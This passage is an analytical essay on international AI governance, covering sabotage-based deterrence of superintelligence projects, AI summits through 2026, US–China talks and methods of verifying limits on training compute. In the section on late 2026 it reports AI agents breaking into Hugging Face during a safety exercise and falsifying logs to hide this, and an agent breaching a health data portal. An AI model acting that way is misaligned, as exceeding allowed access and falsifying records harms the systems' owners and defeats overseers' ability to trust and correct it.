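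Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a determined state. Developers keep copies of their work and can restore an earlier version after an attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If each attack on an AI project destroyed three months of work and the attacker managed one a year, a three-year project would take nearly four. The attacks would halt the project only if each destroyed as much work as the project had done since the last one.

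Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if it raced and its rivals sabotaged it, so it may as well race. In the formula above, restraint would then be worth 0 instead of 3, and the threat would deter a state only if sabotage were certain to succeed.

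That objection assumes that restraint means stopping AI altogether. If a state could keep most of the benefits of AI while its rivals also held back from superintelligence, restraint would be worth much more than a wrecked programme. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and might choose safer methods that were less likely to provoke an attack. If it refused every demand for openness, other governments would also have a clearer idea of its intentions.

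But protection might eventually succeed. Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expect a motivated state to consider building data centres underground or spreading training across many sites. Training is also getting cheaper. A commenter on Delaney's review calculated that if the cost of training a model falls by two-thirds every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $4 million in five years. A state could hide a project of that size far more easily.

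### The risk of retaliation

An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear strategy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Missile strikes would be more dangerous because, according to Delaney, China seems to have no long-range missiles that the United States could recognise in flight as non-nuclear. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the RAND commentary's view that the threat of sabotage isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

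The milder forms of sabotage are much easier to believe in. Suppose a state considers domination half as bad as nuclear war. Let q be the chance that a rival's project will lead to domination if nobody interferes, s the chance that an attack stops it, and n the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. The attack is worth making when

q > 2n/[1 − (1 − n)(1 − s)].

| Form of attack | Chance that it stops the project (s) | Chance of nuclear war (n) | How likely domination has to be (q) |
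|---|---|---|---|
| Covert interference | 20% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Open cyberattack | 40% | 1% | 5% |
| Missile strikes | 70% | 20% | 53% |
| Missile strikes on a state that has vowed to retaliate | 70% | 40% | 98% |

With these invented figures, even a slightly worried government would have reason to interfere covertly, but almost nothing would persuade it to launch missiles at a state that had promised to strike back. The attacks most likely to stop a project are therefore the hardest to threaten convincingly. Attacks that only slow a project down may happen even if no state has crossed a red line.

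In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways the race could lead to preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. A state with AGI would know what the technology could do, whereas a state that was behind would have to risk war based on a forecast. MAIM is mainly a defence against the second of these dangers.

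The newsletter Import AI, discussing a revised version of the paper, warns that advisers who convince government leaders that AI will transform the world could also make them readier to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports something similar from RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first state to have AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

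MAIM therefore requires an unusual combination of beliefs, in which governments take superintelligence seriously enough to risk a war over it but not so seriously that they would refuse to give way when their own project is attacked.

### Punishing research instead of attack

Nuclear deterrence punishes an attack, and each side's forces can survive long enough to retaliate, whereas MAIM would punish research before anyone had attacked. Wildeford and Delaney compare the two on seven points and find deterrence worse or more doubtful for AI on all of them. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can usually tell who launched it. Both sides understand what will follow, and warheads do not escape human control by themselves.

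Hendrycks and Khoja think this comparison is partly unfair, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation and so sabotage can deter even if the attacker is never identified. They compare MAIM instead to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and want it to last only until states can verify each other's restraint. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It has also refused to let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025, which suggests that preventive attacks can make verification harder.

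The ABM Treaty, under which the superpowers left their cities exposed, is a closer precedent for leaving something valuable undefended. Neither side could have saved its own cities by destroying the other's, because the missiles that could retaliate were elsewhere. Under MAIM, however, a frightened rival would want to destroy the exposed data centres themselves. Mazarr therefore argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

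The two camps also disagree about who would be the aggressor. The RAND commentary calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these words describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They admit that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument is reasonable for a project that is a bid for dominance. But the same computers and researchers may also be working on medicines or business software, and outsiders may not be able to tell the difference until late.

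### Restraint or constant sabotage

MAIM would be a restraint regime if states mostly held back and the attacks stayed hypothetical, but a new low-welfare equilibrium if they continually sabotaged one another, hid their work and kept racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), written for RAND, models the second outcome as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow faster if both countries cooperate than if both sabotage, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse. Repetition often helps cooperation, but it can hinder it when an early advantage carries over into later rounds. Cooperation becomes possible in the model once it includes growing dangers that both countries share,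 such as misuse or loss of control.

Role-playing exercises have had similar results. Abecassis reports that teams representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret while both kept developing AI, though more slowly. Abecassis had not seen an exercise in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted development.

Assuming the United States leads, Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. On these estimates, the chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The reader who calculated the falling cost of training put the chance of some milder form of sabotage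 at about 60 per cent, and expected a few years of steady cyberattacks while both countries kept advancing.

Slower progress could still be valuable because it gives safety researchers more time. But sabotage also makes projects more secretive and developers less willing to admit when something has gone wrong. If an AI system started behaving strangely, its developers might not know whether they had lost control of it or a rival had tampered with it. The RAND commentary warns that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

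Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of the dangers critics describe come from a race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states will spy on one another's projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, so it is better to make the threats more orderly through agreed steps of escalation and regular talks. They are probably right that governments won't need a doctrine to begin spying, but some parts of the proposal would change what governments do. For example, leaving projects poorly protected so that rivals can sabotage them also makes it easier for criminals and other states to steal the models. This works against another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. The proposal is much more persuasive as a way to reach a verified agreement than as a way to keep the peace by itself for many years.

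### Later versions and what governments have done

Abecassis would keep the threat but move the red line to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see such a breach much earlier and would have more time to respond. But states would have to give up advanced AI in general, including many uses that threaten nobody, which lowers the value of restraint and makes the threat harder to accept.

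Another approach is to attach the threat to a treaty. In a 2023 article for TIME, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on frontier AI development, with member states willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An agreed rule would make an attack more legitimate and clarify what would trigger it. But great powers would have to accept punishment they could not veto, as under the Baruch Plan. Any state strong enough to need deterring from building superintelligence also probably has nuclear weapons or an ally that does.

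Others have proposed involving more states and combining deterrence with international control of the most advanced projects. More states would be more likely to catch a secret project. If five states each had a 50 per cent chance of noticing one, at least one would do so 97 per cent of the time. But if each also had a 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 23 per cent. A wider arrangement would therefore need a joint decision before anyone acted, which takes time. Russia is a particular worry because it has little prospect of winning an AI race. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might therefore prefer preventive war if it could neither sabotage its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

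Several RAND researchers want to make sabotage less tempting instead. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while protecting and dispersing their own systems so that neither could gain much by breaking the promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on the Cold War practice of making forces able to survive a first strike. This approach is suitable if AI improves gradually and no single breakthrough is decisive, as Mazarr expects. If a sudden breakthrough were possible, well-protected projects would be the most dangerous, because nobody could stop them.

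No government appears to have adopted MAIM. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms, since American officials expected to stay ahead and Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI mattered as much as inventing it. But attacking AI projects has moved closer to ordinary policy debate. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, considers what the United States should do if China were about to develop AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes suggesting that Washington try sabotage and describing missiles and bombs as the final and "most dangerous" option. Stokes also urged American agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify such an attack. These plans are meant to stop China rather than restrain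 both countries, and they don't ask the United States to leave its own data centres open to attack.

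## Attempts at international agreement on frontier AI

Since 2023, governments have held summits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Dozens have signed declarations, but none has accepted an international limit on how powerful its AI may become. The United States and China have only held talks and promised to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents.

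### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and commissioned an international scientific report. Several Western governments and leading companies also agreed that public institutes should test new models before release, but China did not join that agreement.

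At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework naming the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not control those risks. This promise comes closer to a limit than any other in the series. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a framework, and about a dozen companies eventually published one. But each company chose its own risk thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

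The Seoul promises soon came under strain. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the safety information that usually accompanies a new model, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its promises. A month later OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This protects OpenAI from being put at a disadvantage by precautions its rivals don't take, but if every company had such a clause, the least careful company could lead all the others to relax their requirements.

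The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 dropped most of the safety agenda. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that China was among the signatories of a statement on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, notes that the statement contained nothing concrete about AI risks and did not mention the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says that participants who wanted to discuss security threats and company safety frameworks had to meet in hotels around the city. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain found the text too vague and too weak on national security, whereas Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation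 could hold the industry back.

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. By then the summits and the British and American testing institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. But the institutes kept testing models, so some of the technical work begun at Bletchley outlasted the political interest in it.

### The revival of late 2026

Interest in an international agreement returned after AI systems began causing trouble outside the laboratory. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

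On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal for control of frontier AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It mentions systems that had recently got round the safeguards in their tests. Stubb and Støre ask companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The appeal does not define the thresholds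 (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and neither the United States nor China was among its first signatories.

President Macron then convened governments and companies for the Paris Call of 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four civil society groups. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of their commitments. Developers will disclose the known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public archive and improve their warnings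 about serious incidents, including any loss of control. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

These promises are more specific than those of 2025, and the public archive would give outsiders something to check. But the French announcement set no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain and Japan attended the meeting but were not among the first to sign. The American Treasury Secretary also attended.

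Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of American or Chinese commitments at Bridgetown.

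The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) reports that the General Assembly set up both in August 2025, and that the panel's first report, in July 2026, named superintelligence that might be hard to control as one of the risks. Campaigners wanted governments to agree on clear, verifiable and enforceable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but there is no sign of such an agreement.

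| Text | Who joined | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Whether the scientific report appears, which it has |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first | Whether each company has published a framework |
| Paris statement (2025) | 58 countries | Almost nothing |
| Norway–Finland call (2026) | 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | Whether governments start talks on an institution |
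| Paris Call (2026) | 17 states and 10 developers by 20 November | Whether test results and risk disclosures appear |
| US–China incident channel (2026) | The United States and China | Nothing yet |

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made little progress towards agreement on AI in 2025. In July the United States published its plan to win the AI race, and days later China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. In September the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

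The mood improved in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to start an official dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. That is an easier subject than limits on their own AI, because both governments want to stop criminals and terrorists. Officials held the first session in September, as part of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI, although officials from both countries had met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024.

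Later in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that nobody has made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the job.

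The channel would also need to carry evidence. If an AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, the American government would deny ordering the attack whether or not it had done so. The denial would be more convincing if American engineers could quickly send the agent's logs, though China might still suspect a forgery. Sharing logs would probably also reveal something about how American systems work.

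The Shenzhen summit in November did not settle these questions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted closer coordination against AI's security risks, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes the talks as friendly but without a major breakthrough. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military AI that Bessent described.

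### Dafoe's conditions for cooperation

*AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (Dafoe, 2018) sets out six conditions that should make cooperation on powerful AI more likely. Dafoe thought that the first two in the table might favour such cooperation and that the other four did not.

| Cooperation is more likely when rivals | Dafoe's view in 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both see a strong interest in a deal | Possible, if they came to fear a catastrophe | More leaders are worried, but the United States still puts winning first |
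| Trust each other in other matters | Fairly good by the standards of past arms races | Worse, apart from the presidents' personal relationship |
| Agree on simple terms that define compliance | Unfavourable | Unchanged |
| Can check compliance easily, publicly and fast | Unfavourable, though new techniques might help | Better on paper, but no states have tried it |
| Would lose little if the other cheated | Unfavourable, though new techniques might help | Probably worse |
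| Would gain little by cheating | Unfavourable | Probably worse |

The number of leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, according to Global Issues. But leaders can be concerned about AI without wanting to limit it. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation". An incident channel is compatible with this view because it reduces the risk of accidental conflict without slowing competition.

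Trust between the United States and China has come to depend more on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but Trump has two years left in office, and an agreement on AI might have to last much longer. Each country's trade restrictions have also given the other practical reasons to expect the worst.

The lack of simple terms is easier to fix. The naval powers of 1922 easily defined a ton, but the United States and China have not even agreed on a name for the technology. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House said the two countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI. The article also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely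 for the foreseeable future".

Dafoe said that cheating on an agreement would do less damage if break-out took a long time and near-term AI was predictably not transformative. Both conditions were easier to believe in 2018. Now that AI helps to improve AI, governments have more reason to fear that a secret project could accelerate before anyone noticed it.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

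Zaidi and Dafoe argue that six differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons: its civilian uses, its value, the spread of expertise, how hard it is to discern its dangers, how hard it is to verify limits on it, and the continuing benefits of further advances.

Events since then have changed their judgement about discernible risk the most. People could see what the atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, while the greatest dangers of AI were still largely theoretical. The break-ins of 2026 gave governments real cases to investigate, and the Norwegian and Finnish leaders cited such cases in their appeal. But there has not yet been an AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima, so leaders can still reasonably doubt the larger danger.

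Few companies can make or afford the chips that the best models need, so only a few states, perhaps only two, would at first have to agree on a limit at the frontier. But Chinese companies release open-weight models that trail the best American ones by months, so many more states could soon have to agree.

Concentration also makes verification easier, since inspectors can count chips and find large data centres. Zaidi and Dafoe's remaining points look stronger than before. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI because it has so many uses, and nothing suggests that further advances will soon stop being valuable.

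### Checking a limit on large training runs

Most proposals for a verifiable limit would cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Inspectors can estimate how many operations a given number of chips could perform in a given time more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is. For example, an Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice during training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore require about 29,000 of these chips running for 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts.

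Inspectors would begin by counting chips. They could record each one as it left one of the few factories able to make it, then check that it was where its owner said. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with the company's servers. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal goes from a server to a chip and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

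To find undeclared sites, governments would look for large electricity supplies, cooling equipment and unusual purchases. They would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme in 2023 in which chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and their owner would keep records of the whole run. Inspectors would pick some fingerprints at random and repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether the records could have produced them. They could then detect an undeclared run without copying the model, which would ease the transparency–security trade-off.

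*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes how states might combine such methods in six largely independent layers. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If each layer independently caught half of all violations, the six together would miss one in 64. But a secret data centre with unregistered chips would escape all three technical layers, and at the same rate the other three would miss one such site in eight. Baker and colleagues also warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these devices.

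### Why a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek's V3, released five months later, took less than a tenth as many and did about as well or better on many tests. The table below assumes that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and that this requirement falls by two-thirds every year. It also assumes that the state has a million registered chips, all as fast as an H100, and that inspectors check some at random.

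| Years from now | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Power needed | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 100 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1.5 megawatts | 2,800 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.17 megawatts | 25,000 |

After five years the run would need about as much power as 140 American homes, so satellites would be of little use in finding it. Smuggled chips would be an even greater problem, because random checks of registered chips can't find them. Smugglers may have brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If all of them were as fast as an H100, they would be enough for nearly five runs of today's size at once.

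A treaty could lower the limit every year, but that would bring more and more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed a draft agreement that would start with a very low limit, banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, which leaves a wide safety margin against cheating with groups of chips too small to be monitored. Even so, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Those restrictions would be much harder to verify, because a few people can do such research with little equipment, and they would interfere with much harmless science.

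Total training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a system can do. A developer can improve a finished model by running it for longer on each problem, or distil a large model into a small one. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor how companies run their models as well as how they build them. A limit on large training runs might delay a given capability by several years, but it could not prevent it permanently.

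### Sharing technology to prevent a race

States might also persuade rivals not to race by giving them something they want. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain like the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that forgo nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

In the model, one state starts several discoveries ahead of another. In each period, either state can spend resources on research, which may bring a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. Most discoveries are moderately useful, but any of them may be "transformative AI", which ends the race. From then on, the winner gains in every period and the loser suffers a loss. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one that it has already tested. If either state breaks the bargain,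 both race from then on.

Cash payments would not work as well as sharing discoveries, because a leader too far ahead to lose would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to rejoin the race.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and if it is three or more, the leader is safe enough to prefer keeping everything to itself. Even then, the laggard keeps researching, because ordinary discoveries are valuable in their own right. A period of research brings a distant laggard benefits worth about 3.4 over time, at an expected cost of 1.25.

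Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". It arises when discoveries come quickly, ordinary ones bring moderate benefits, each is unlikely to be transformative, and a great deal depends on who wins. If ordinary discoveries are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race anyway, and if they are worth too much, it races however large the gap. In the middle case, high stakes make the bargain easier because a leader with more to lose will share even when it is further ahead.

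The bargain does not need perfect monitoring. A laggard that can cheat a little may be more willing to join, and large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that are hard to hide. But the bargain only halves the number of states doing dangerous research, since the leader continues. It also requires the laggard to accept that only the leader will eventually have transformative AI. China would be unlikely to agree. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China, and American export controls are close to the opposite of this policy.

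The idea seems better suited to countries that have little prospect of reaching the frontier but could one day help a rogue project or start their own. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres wants a fund for AI in developing countries to start with about $3 billion, which is about 0.4 per cent of what the largest American technology companies may invest in 2026. Berliner Zeitung notes that the summit's declaration names no donors. Nobody has asked the recipients to give anything up in return.

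### The case for a negotiated limit

A negotiated limit could give safety researchers much more time than the seven months or so the United States could gain by slowing down alone. If the United States and China both went at half speed for four years, researchers would have two extra years, and neither country would have to give up its position. A limit would also reduce each government's fear that the other is about to make a breakthrough. It could begin with measures useful in themselves, such as registering chips and reporting accidents, so that each side could see how the other behaved before risking more.

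Critics reply that a rival would cheat. Cheating is likely enough that no government should sign without inspection, but the damage depends on how far a secret project could get. Suppose both countries agree to stop, but one secretly continues at a third of its normal pace. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding the project each month, it will last ten months on average and make about three months' worth of progress, which is less than the present gap between the two countries. If the monthly chance is only 2 per cent, the project will last more than four years on average and make about 17 months' worth of progress. It might also go much faster than a third of the normal pace if the secret AIs could speed up their own development. The case for a limit is therefore stronger before AI can do most AI research than after.

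Others fear that a body able to control everyone's AI could become a lasting tyranny. The seriousness of this danger depends on the body's design. Dafoe's agenda describes four kinds of international agency. The weakest would only set safety standards. Another would also verify compliance, as the IAEA does, but leave punishment to states. A stronger agency would enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would control the dangerous technology, as the authority in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have done. Støre proposes an agency like the IAEA, and the framework Guterres wants is weaker still, so neither comes close to world government.

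Verification equipment could itself be dangerous. If inspectors could switch off chips remotely, whoever controlled the switch could cripple another country's economy. Requiring separate keys from several governments would reduce that risk, but any of them could then block an emergency shutdown. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, instead wants every country that buys an AI system to have the right to turn it off. This would protect small states without requiring a central authority, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model inside the country that built it.

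The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch thinks a global agreement is the wrong priority. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiations will take years while companies carry on as before. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws on AI and hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This would be quicker, and a government that made its own companies report accidents would also have reports to share through the incident channel. But American executives already warn that such rules would let China win the race, and enforcement in American and European courts would not resolve that concern because those courts cannot bind Chinese companies in China.
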